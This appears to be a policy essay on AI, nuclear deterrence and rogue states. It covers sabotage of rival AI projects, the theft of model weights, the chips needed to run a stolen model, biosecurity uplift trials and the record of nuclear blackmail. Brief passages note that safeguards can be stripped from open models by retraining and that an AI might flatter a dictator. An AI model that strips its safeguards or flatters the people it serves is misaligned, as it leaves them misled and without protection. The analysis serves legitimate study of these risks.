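| Separate targets | Chance that none survives, at 99% each | Probability needed per target for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.95% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.83% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.49% |

An attacker can gain far more from one failure that affects the whole arsenal than from better aim. If a cyberattack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping every order to fire, and the attacker otherwise destroys each of 300 warheads with 99 per cent probability, the whole attack succeeds about 81 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of the cyberattack. Sealed letters and separate radio networks are so valuable because they prevent one fault from disabling everything.

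The attacker can suffer shared failures too. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, Lieber and Press's figure, and misses are independent, four warheads aimed at each of 300 silos would destroy them all about 97 per cent of the time. But if one error in the guidance software affects all four, the extra warheads hardly help. Likewise, a decoy that fools an AI once may fool it everywhere. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has deceived the whole search system, the attack can't be more than 90 per cent reliable, however good the weapons are.

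No attacker could measure these probabilities beforehand, because it can't rehearse a strike on every submarine and silo at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know exactly where all of China's weapons were, and whether he would risk the country on that claim. A dictator would face the same question, and his AI might also be telling him what he wants to hear.

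Some strategists think destroying only 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons would still be worth a lot, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academics reply that the remaining tenth of a large arsenal would still be devastating. Rulers differ in how much loss they would accept, and one who doesn't depend on his people might accept more. Mao told Communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone, though he never started such a war.

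Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably hold, because the attacker must solve every problem at once, while the defender only has to spoil one part of the plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to work, even against superintelligence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes a lot of hype in the AI industry's claims on the subject.

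Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast progress, which could let an attacker act before the defender has time to respond. The defender would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but it might not notice new software that found its launchers in data the attacker already had. A superintelligence might also find a method that nobody has thought of, and Rendall and colleagues compare people who try to rule this out to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but not a reason to think that such a method exists.

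### Why a rival might not wait

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AI threatens deterrence, they expect countries to take great risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead.

The greatest of these risks is a preventive attack, in which a country strikes a rival before the rival becomes too strong. Rendall and colleagues think this may not happen, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and AI that was visibly and rapidly improving itself might seem just as threatening. Miles Brundage argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General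 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that Cold War experience offers limited reassurance, because deterrence took a long time to become fairly stable, whereas AI could change the balance in weeks or months.

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the nuclear risks countries accept depend on both technological progress and their beliefs about it. Even if it was mistaken, a government that thought its missiles were about to become useless might let junior officers fire them or hand the launch decision to a computer.

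In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to make this situation more stable, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked likely to give a rival dominance. The sabotage would start with measures such as cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this sabotage would come before the rival had an AI it could attack with. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think it is feasible because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground.

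Critics doubt that states would see the danger in time. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis thinks AI that does its own research could become superintelligent within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take months to years according to most forecasts, and that agreed inspections would provide more warning. If they are right about the speed, a rival would have time to act, but it might also have time to catch up. Delaney observes that very fast progress would take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Sabotage would therefore matter most if the speed of progress were somewhere in between.

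Red lines are also hard to draw for AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can expand its AI projects gradually without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line, and add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because automated research is harder to notice than a blackout. A company can automate its research one task at a time, and even its own staff may not agree on when the process is complete.

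The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warn that poor intelligence might lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that a race makes escalation more likely, but they expect any such system of deterrence to be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore supports avoiding a race more than it supports relying on sabotage.

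Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that Chinese threats or sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down.

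The roles would be reversed in Aschenbrenner's scenario. If China were about to pull far ahead, the United States could try to disable its data centres long before any Chinese weapon threatened American submarines. Delaney suggests that an attacker could also sabotage a rival's AI without destroying anything, by planting hidden code in it or merely claiming to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use the AI in its armed forces. The possibility of hidden code would especially trouble a ruler who planned to replace his human guards with the same AI. As long as the United States is ahead, however, China and Russia have more reason to consider sabotage than it does.

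### Would coercion be enough?

A state that can't disarm its nuclear rivals might still use its wealth, hackers and drones to force them to give in. Such pressure has a poor record. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still can't make it give up what it cares about most. He argues that the outcome between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will risk more. Threats to a government's survival or territory are therefore likely to fail, because those are what it would be most willing to use nuclear weapons to protect.

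Even a nuclear monopoly did not give the United States this kind of control. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with the bomb, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from installing Communist governments across Eastern Europe.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's vital interests much better than they protect anything else. The United States has not gone to war with Russia over Ukraine. A China with far better weapons might calculate that no American president would sacrifice Los Angeles to save Taiwan. It could also act slowly or anonymously, such as by weakening a rival with untraceable cyberattacks, so that the victim never had a clear reason to fire. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might release a disease and withhold the cure. That would be much riskier, because a dying country that guessed who was responsible could still launch its missiles.

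An authoritarian state with a long lead in AI could therefore dominate much of the world without disarming any nuclear power, since more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. This would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage because its nuclear rivals would remain independent. Non-nuclear countries with a nuclear ally would have to decide whether to trust that ally's promise to defend them. Japan and South Korea, which both have advanced nuclear industries, could probably build their own weapons within a few years and would have a strong reason to start early.

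## Could a rogue state obtain the AI and build a weapon of annihilation?

Aschenbrenner's main example of a rogue state is North Korea. In Situational Awareness, he cites an American assessment that the country has a national programme to develop and produce biological weapons. If North Korea stole a superintelligent model, it could put "millions of superintelligences" to work on these weapons and would no longer depend on its "small circle of top scientists".

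### How good is the evidence about North Korea?

The US State Department (2025) still assesses that North Korea has a dedicated, national-level offensive biological weapons programme, and that it has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s. Aschenbrenner quoted an American assessment that the country had "limited ability" to genetically engineer biological products. The 2025 report says it has this capability, without calling it limited, and cites North Korea's State Academy of Sciences among its sources. The department is more cautious about Iran. It thinks Iran still intends to research biological weapons, but doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep open the option of producing them.

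Research alone can count as a weapons "programme" under the State Department's definition, provided the leadership has approved it and the purpose is a weapon. 38 North's *North Korea and Biological Weapons* (2020) reviewed 20 years of American and South Korean statements and found nothing in the official public record to show that North Korea had an advanced programme. The State Department first accused North Korea of having a mature programme, then mentioned only its research facilities for nearly a decade, then returned to the earlier accusation. NTI's *North Korea Biological Overview* also finds no definitive information about the programme's status.

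Some of the evidence for a North Korean biological weapons program is weaker than it looks. According to 38 North's *Why We Should be Skeptical About Recent Reports* (2019), defectors often repeat second-hand stories or things they have read in the press. When Kim Jong Un toured a biotechnology institute in 2015, some observers suspected a weapons plant, but the photographs show none of the protective clothing or military security such a plant would need. The United States and the Soviet Union spent huge sums on biological weapons over several decades and had fatal accidents. North Korea is unlikely to have matched their programs while also building nuclear weapons and missiles.

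If North Korea's programme barely exists, AI would have fewer laboratories and trained staff to work with, though a country with few experts would also gain the most from artificial ones. Aschenbrenner suggests that talent is the main constraint, but this is a guess, because nobody outside North Korea knows what most limits the programme.

### Ways to get the model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal such a file and described five levels of security against them. The highest level should stop even a top-priority operation by the most capable states, but RAND thought developers would need their governments' help to reach it.

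North Korea probably isn't among the most capable states, so less than perfect security might keep it out. But it is very good at stealing. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. It also places workers inside Western companies. *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (Sokolin, 2026) reports American sanctions on people involved in schemes in which North Korean IT workers defraud American businesses to raise money for North Korea's weapons programmes. One such worker with the right access at an AI company might be able to steal the AI without hacking anything.

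A rogue state might be able to obtain a superintelligent model without stealing it, by waiting for someone to publish one. This could happen if open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by about four months, though developers or their governments might refuse to release a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards with further training.

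North Korea and Iran already use commercial AI through ordinary accounts. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other state-backed hackers it had identified, and that North Koreans used it to draft job applications. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers relied on Claude to get and keep programming jobs they lacked the skills to do. Public reports like these are mostly about hacking, fraud and propaganda.

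A state that used a hosted model for weapons research would risk discovery. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, which it could not have done if they had been running a stolen copy on their own chips. A state could also rent chips abroad through front companies and run a stolen model there, but the data centre's owner might notice, or a government might order the owner to cut the customer off.

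Distillation is less useful to a weak state than to Chinese companies. It requires enough chips to train a new model, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. The developer can also block answers to questions about weapons, so the copy would not learn them.

North Korea would need none of this if an ally handed over the weights or ran the model on its behalf. *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the European Union imposed sanctions in October on Russian entities that it accuses of contributing to North Korea's weapons of mass destruction. Many experts believe that China gave Pakistan a tested nuclear bomb design in the early 1980s, which would be a precedent for such help. But Russia and China both border North Korea, and neither would want a contagious weapon next door. An ally that only lent its data centre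 could also monitor the work and stop it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments control AI chips much as they control uranium, by tracking where the chips are and stopping smugglers. It also calls for better security for model weights and safeguards against misuse. The comparison with uranium fits chips well, since only a few factories can make them, but anyone who steals one copy of the weights can make as many more as they like. After a theft, the main limit on what the thief could do would be the number of chips they had.

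### How many chips would it take?

Suppose one chip can serve ten copies of the model at once, draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, and costs $30,000.

| Copies running at once | Chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 kilowatts | $3 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | $30 million |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 15 megawatts | $300 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 150 megawatts | $3 billion |

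North Korea would struggle to get enough chips to run a million copies. They would cost about a tenth of its annual economic output, by South Korean estimates, and more than the $2 billion or so that it stole in cryptocurrency in 2025. Smuggling them would also be hard. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though with very wide uncertainty, and China has far more buyers and money, and far more trade in which to hide the chips.

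Over a year, the chips would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the electricity North Korea generates. A dictator who puts weapons first could supply that much, but the site would be hot, conspicuous and easy to bomb. Power would be less of an obstacle in Iran, which generates about fifteen times as much electricity.

But a single weapons project almost certainly doesn't need a million copies. A thousand AI scientists running day and night would work as many hours as 4,200 people on a 40-hour week. They would need only 100 chips, which could sit in a basement and run on a diesel generator. A laboratory with room for fifty experiments at a time would hardly have enough work for even this many scientists.

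A superintelligent model might need many more chips than the example assumes. If each copy needed ten chips to itself, a thousand copies would take 10,000 chips and 15 megawatts and cost $300 million, which North Korea could still afford. Chip controls can therefore keep a weak state from training its own superintelligence, but they probably can't stop it from running a stolen one on a small scale, assuming the model obeys the thief.

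### From instructions to a weapon

Even with good instructions, the state would have to obtain materials and then produce, test, store and deliver the weapon. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with biological weapons all failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps with the physical work. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

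Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

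These results were much weaker than the models' test scores had suggested. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A common explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better, so a repeat of the experiment today might find a larger effect.

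SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out this reanalysis with RAND, doubts that attackers' inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. If so, AI matters a great deal for a lone attacker who has the skills but not the knowledge. The implications are less clear for a government, which can train or hire people with both.

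AI already helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews one study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The evidence from laboratories is more limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory trials, which had eight and ten participants.

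How much AI helps trained scientists is more relevant to North Korea, but no published trial seems to have measured this in a laboratory. Anthropic tested only the planning stage in 2026. Biologists with doctorates who used AI to plan a dangerous project scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though no plan was good enough to work. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less than novices relative to what they can already do. A small improvement could still matter more for a state, because states have their own specialists, equipment and data.

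Developers now judge the risk of releasing a model by comparing it with an existing one, as a newer trial shows. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that novices who planned a hypothetical biological weapon with the company's model, Beam, produced worse plans than those who used Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether a release increases the risk, but it doesn't show that the existing model is safe. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow without any single release looking reckless.

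Other leading developers have taken the risk seriously enough to restrict their models. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology as a precaution, a rating for models that might help a novice create a known biological threat. It did not apply its higher rating, "Critical", which is for models that could help an expert create a dangerous new one. Most of these protections work only while the developer is running the model, so they would not restrain a state that had stolen it.

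More help in the laboratory wouldn't raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker would still need the materials and the intent to attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of Hong's trial found a fivefold improvement.

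A government can overcome many of the obstacles that stop individuals because it can build its own equipment, order its scientists to take risks and keep trying for years. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, and that other countries have to deter such a programme instead.

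Testing is probably the hardest step to speed up. A superintelligence might predict from simulations how a new disease would behave, but its owner could not be sure without seeing the disease spread among people, and by then it would be hard to contain or keep secret. Countries that want nuclear weapons, by contrast, mostly lack the uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce. Knowing this, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025. Better scientific advice would not have hidden or protected them.

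### How close do known weapons come to annihilation?

"Annihilation" can mean anything from the destruction of a city to the death of nearly everyone in a country. North Korea can already destroy a city. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 nuclear warheads. If all of them exploded in South Korean cities and each killed as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, about 140,000, 7 million people would die, or roughly one South Korean in seven. The toll could be higher, because the bomb North Korea tested in 2017 was several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

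South Korea might not survive such an attack as a functioning state, but most of its people would. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, or about 3 per cent of the world's population. A disease would have to kill some 18 times that share to kill half of a nation. Among known weapons, only the largest nuclear arsenals come close to annihilation on a wider scale. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. North Korea has about one per cent as many warheads as either country.

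To threaten an entire population with death, a rogue state would therefore need a new kind of weapon. Situational Awareness describes two hypothetical examples: a disease that spreads silently and then kills on command, and mosquito-sized drones that carry poison to every member of an enemy nation. Against South Korea, the drones would have to find more than 50 million people. Mass-producing them would take an industrial base that a poor country with a few hundred smuggled chips would not have.

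A new disease would take much less industry to make, so it is the more serious possibility. AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to a successful laboratory test. They think the barriers are shrinking. A superintelligence would by definition be much better at biology than any person, so the absence of such a weapon today is only weak evidence that a superintelligence could not make one.

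The attacker would also have to survive. A contagious disease would probably reach North Korea's own 26 million people, and vaccinating them all in advance would be hard to hide. Aschenbrenner suggests that a weapon might target particular ethnic groups, but such a weapon would not spare North Koreans in an attack on the South, because people on both sides of the border have the same ancestry.

Hacking requires no laboratory, so it is probably the first kind of attack a weak state could carry out with stolen AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list attacks on critical infrastructure among the main dangers from rogue actors. A long blackout could kill many people in hospitals and cold homes, but engineers would eventually restore the power.

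### What could defenders do with better AI?

The countries that North Korea might threaten would probably have better models, and certainly far more chips. If the stolen model was four months old, they would have had four months to search for weapons it might design and prepare defenses. But they could not prepare for every weapon, and North Korea would need only one that works.

Defenders could use AI to find the programme before it produced anything, by comparing satellite images with records of equipment purchases and with the topics on which North Korean scientists have stopped publishing. This would be difficult, because a biological laboratory can look like any other laboratory and 100 chips in a basement are hard to detect. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what their customers are buying, though a state could avoid these checks by making its own DNA.

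AI could help design a vaccine once a disease was spreading, but vaccine design is already quick. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. AI would have to shorten the trials and the manufacturing to make a large difference. A government facing a much deadlier disease might accept shorter trials, and factories built in advance could start production before the trials finished.

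Until then, defenders would have to slow the disease. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 people and the number infected doubles every five days. After 100 days it would reach about 100 million. If masks, filtered air and early detection lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, it would reach only 3,200. These measures also work against a new disease, as long as it spreads through the air. South Korea's government could buy reusable masks for everyone in the country now for some $1.6 billion, at about $30 each.

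## Would threatening annihilation get a rogue state what it wants?

To gain anything from a weapon that could kill most of the people in another country, a small hostile state would have to frighten other governments into giving in without frightening them so much that they attacked first.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling chose the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act or give something up. He thought compellence was usually harder. To deter an invasion, a country can mine its border and wait, showing each day that it will leave the enemy alone if the enemy stays put. To make an enemy withdraw, the country has to act first, set a deadline, say how far the enemy must go, and convince the enemy that no further demand will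 follow.

Very destructive weapons are particularly bad for forcing someone to act. Schelling wrote that if someone threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves, "the threat is not believable until the bomb is actually thrown", and by then the damage is done. In a footnote, he describes a film in which a pirate puts a knife to the throat of a captive who won't say where the money is. The pirate's mate laughs because the captive knows that a dead man can't tell them.

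Schelling preferred pressure that hurts gradually and stops when the victim gives in, such as a blockade. A contagious disease is nearly the opposite, since nobody could withdraw it once it had spread. A state with stolen AI might do better with hacking. It could shut down a rival's power grid for an hour, then for a day, and restore it once the rival gave in.

A coercive threat succeeds only if the victim believes that the weapon works, that the state will use it if the victim refuses, and that the state will not use it if the victim gives in. The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose South Koreans think an attack would kill all 52 million of them, and that the chance of one is 5 per cent if they refuse a demand and 4 per cent if they give in. Giving in would then save 520,000 lives on average. If they thought the chance was 5 per cent either way, giving in would save no lives on average.

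With so many lives at stake, even a slightly believable threat could justify a large concession. But a concession might also invite another demand or show other states that blackmail works. A government that expects either result has a reason to refuse, even when giving in once would do little harm.

### The record of nuclear blackmail

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence on how such threats turn out. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* (2017) covers 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states made a demand and threatened force. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and challengers without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent.

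After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. Nuclear weapons therefore don't seem to make threats more effective, though the data don't show that they make threats less effective either. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) reports a similar result from Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of 348 territorial disputes, in which states with nuclear weapons won concessions 35 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for other states.

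Sechser and Fuhrmann give several reasons why nuclear threats can fail to coerce. A nuclear attack can't free hostages or capture a city intact, and it would turn much of the world against the attacker. The coercer's own survival is also rarely at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept those consequences. American threats did not get the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* back from North Korea in 1968, although North Korea had little to lose by releasing them.

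In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig instead found that when both sides in a crisis had nuclear weapons, the side with more was more likely to win. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that the superior side was over ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, so its opponent backs down.

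| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 threats, with 242 pairs of challenger and target | 20 crises, with 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | States with more nuclear weapons and states with fewer |
| Success | Target meets every demand and challenger uses no force | State achieves its basic goals in the crisis |
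| Result | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | Side with more weapons wins more often |

A state could win one of Kroenig's crises without having threatened anyone. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that his source counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. The Soviet Union had denounced the rescue, but the United States had not demanded anything from the Soviets.

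Kroenig (2013), on the blog The Duck of Minerva, replied that something must be wrong with Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, because some of their results imply that weak states are better at coercion than strong ones. Another possible explanation is that strong states ask for more. If a strong state demands a province and a weak one demands a fishing ground, they may succeed equally often even though the strong state has far more influence. But in these data, only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands.

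Kroenig's result is fragile too. Sechser and Fuhrmann noted in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the superior and inferior sides in his 20 crises won at similar rates. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter more than its size. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

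Neither view is very encouraging for a rogue state. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, its weapon would do little to get its demands met. If Kroenig is right, the United States would normally have the advantage in a crisis with North Korea. An engineered disease could reverse this only if North Korea expected to suffer less from the resulting war than its enemies did.

Most of the cases in both datasets didn't involve a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands backed by an explicit or implied nuclear threat since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: American threats against Japan in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1962, and a Soviet threat against China in 1969. Reclassifying one case would change the 30 per cent success rate by ten percentage points.

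Downes and Glaser argue that a nuclear threat is more likely to work if it surprises the target, provided the coercer can do much more damage than the target can. A government that knew about the danger beforehand could have avoided the dispute or given in earlier. This is the best evidence that a weapon developed secretly with stolen AI might be useful for blackmail.

But the successes were also limited. Japan was already losing the war and surrendered only after atomic bombs had destroyed two of its cities. The Soviet Union withdrew missiles it had just sent to Cuba, in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. China returned to border negotiations. No country in these cases gave up its independence because of a threat alone.

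### The trouble with a weapon that kills everyone

A ruler who threatens to kill everyone also threatens to kill himself, unless he has a vaccine, a shelter or a weapon that spares his side. Vaccinating his people would make the threat more believable, but foreign spies might steal a dose for their governments to copy. If he instead retreated to a shelter with a few thousand supporters, he would lose most of his country, and any surviving enemies might be waiting for him when he came out.

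The ruler would also have to tell his enemies about the weapon, since a secret weapon can't frighten anyone. A nuclear test shows that a bomb works without showing how to stop it, but he would have no equally safe way to prove that a disease works. A sample would help other countries design a vaccine, and they might dismiss a video as an AI-generated fake. They might think he was bluffing if he revealed too little, and they could bomb the weapon if he revealed where he kept it.

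A more frightening threat can also make an attack on the weapon more attractive. Suppose the threatened countries had an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, but the ruler would use it if they failed. Attacking would then carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. They would be safer waiting if they put the risk of waiting at 5 per cent, but safer attacking if they put it at 30 per cent. The ruler could discourage an attack by hiding several copies of the weapon, though each hiding place would add people who might betray him or cause an accident.

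### Would a doomsday machine help?

A ruler might try to make the threat believable by giving up control over whether to carry it out. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine" in which a computer would monitor sensors across the United States and destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and persuasive, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. He also imagined a version that would enforce a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, which is closer to what a blackmailer would want.

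The real system closest to Kahn's was the Soviet Dead Hand, but it would have passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who would have made the final decision (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). It was also meant to deter an attack, not to force concessions.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because a computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically, and others read about the same threat without automation. Automation made members of the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would carry out the threat.

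The researchers also surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Automation made them nine points less willing to support intervention, but their average estimate of the chance of a launch stayed at about 39 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of that estimate when a computer was in charge, because nobody can reason with it in a crisis.

This is evidence that an automated threat might have some effect, but the survey made the threat easier to believe than it would be in practice. Respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have an obvious reason to bluff, and it could not easily prove the system was on, because showing its code to an enemy might reveal a weakness.

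Automation works even less well for compellence. A machine meant to enforce an end to sanctions would have to decide whether a bank that refused a payment was breaking the deal or just being careful. If the ruler could change the machine's instructions, he could cancel the attack or add another demand, so the victim would have reason to doubt both his threat and his promises. If he couldn't change them, nobody could correct the machine's mistakes.

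A ruler could instead make a catastrophe somewhat more likely without making it certain. Schelling compared this to two climbers tied together on a mountain. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. A ruler might do this by letting junior officers decide when to use the weapon. But leaders dislike giving up control. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found that nuclear states made a show of force in 78 per cent of their crises, hardly more than the 74 per cent for other states.

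### From ending sanctions to surrender

Suppose a small state demands an end to sanctions and later demands that a neighbour surrender. For illustration, assume that the neighbour's people would accept a 0.1 per cent risk of death to keep the sanctions and a 25 per cent risk to avoid foreign rule, and that giving in would remove the danger completely. The neighbour would then refuse each demand unless it believed that refusing carried a greater risk than its people would accept.

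| Risk of death if it refuses | Risk of death if it attacks first | When told to end sanctions | When told to surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | Gives in | Refuses |
| 30% | 20% | Gives in | Attacks first |
| 30% | 50% | Gives in | Surrenders |

The neighbour would surrender only if it thought an attack was quite likely and it couldn't reliably destroy the weapon. The ruler would struggle to convince it that he would attack, because he would still have his own country if it refused to surrender, and would probably lose everything if he attacked. The weapon would also kill the people he hoped to rule. Above all, a country that has surrendered can't hold him to his promises, whereas one that has only ended sanctions can impose them again.

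Real governments have been less willing to end sanctions than this example suggests. In 2013 Kim Jong Un threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the UN lifted its sanctions and the United States and South Korea cut back their military exercises. Perkovich lists this among the failed threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, though Downes and Glaser class it as deterrence. North Korea had tested a much more powerful bomb and long-range missiles by the time Kim met Donald Trump in Hanoi in 2019. Kim offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from most of the sanctions, but Trump refused.

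North Korea has won smaller concessions. In 1994 the United States agreed to provide it with fuel oil and help it obtain two nuclear reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. In 2018 Trump suspended some major military exercises with South Korea. Both concessions were part of negotiations, and Washington could reverse them. A state with a more frightening weapon might get somewhat more, especially if it asked for something that other governments were already considering.

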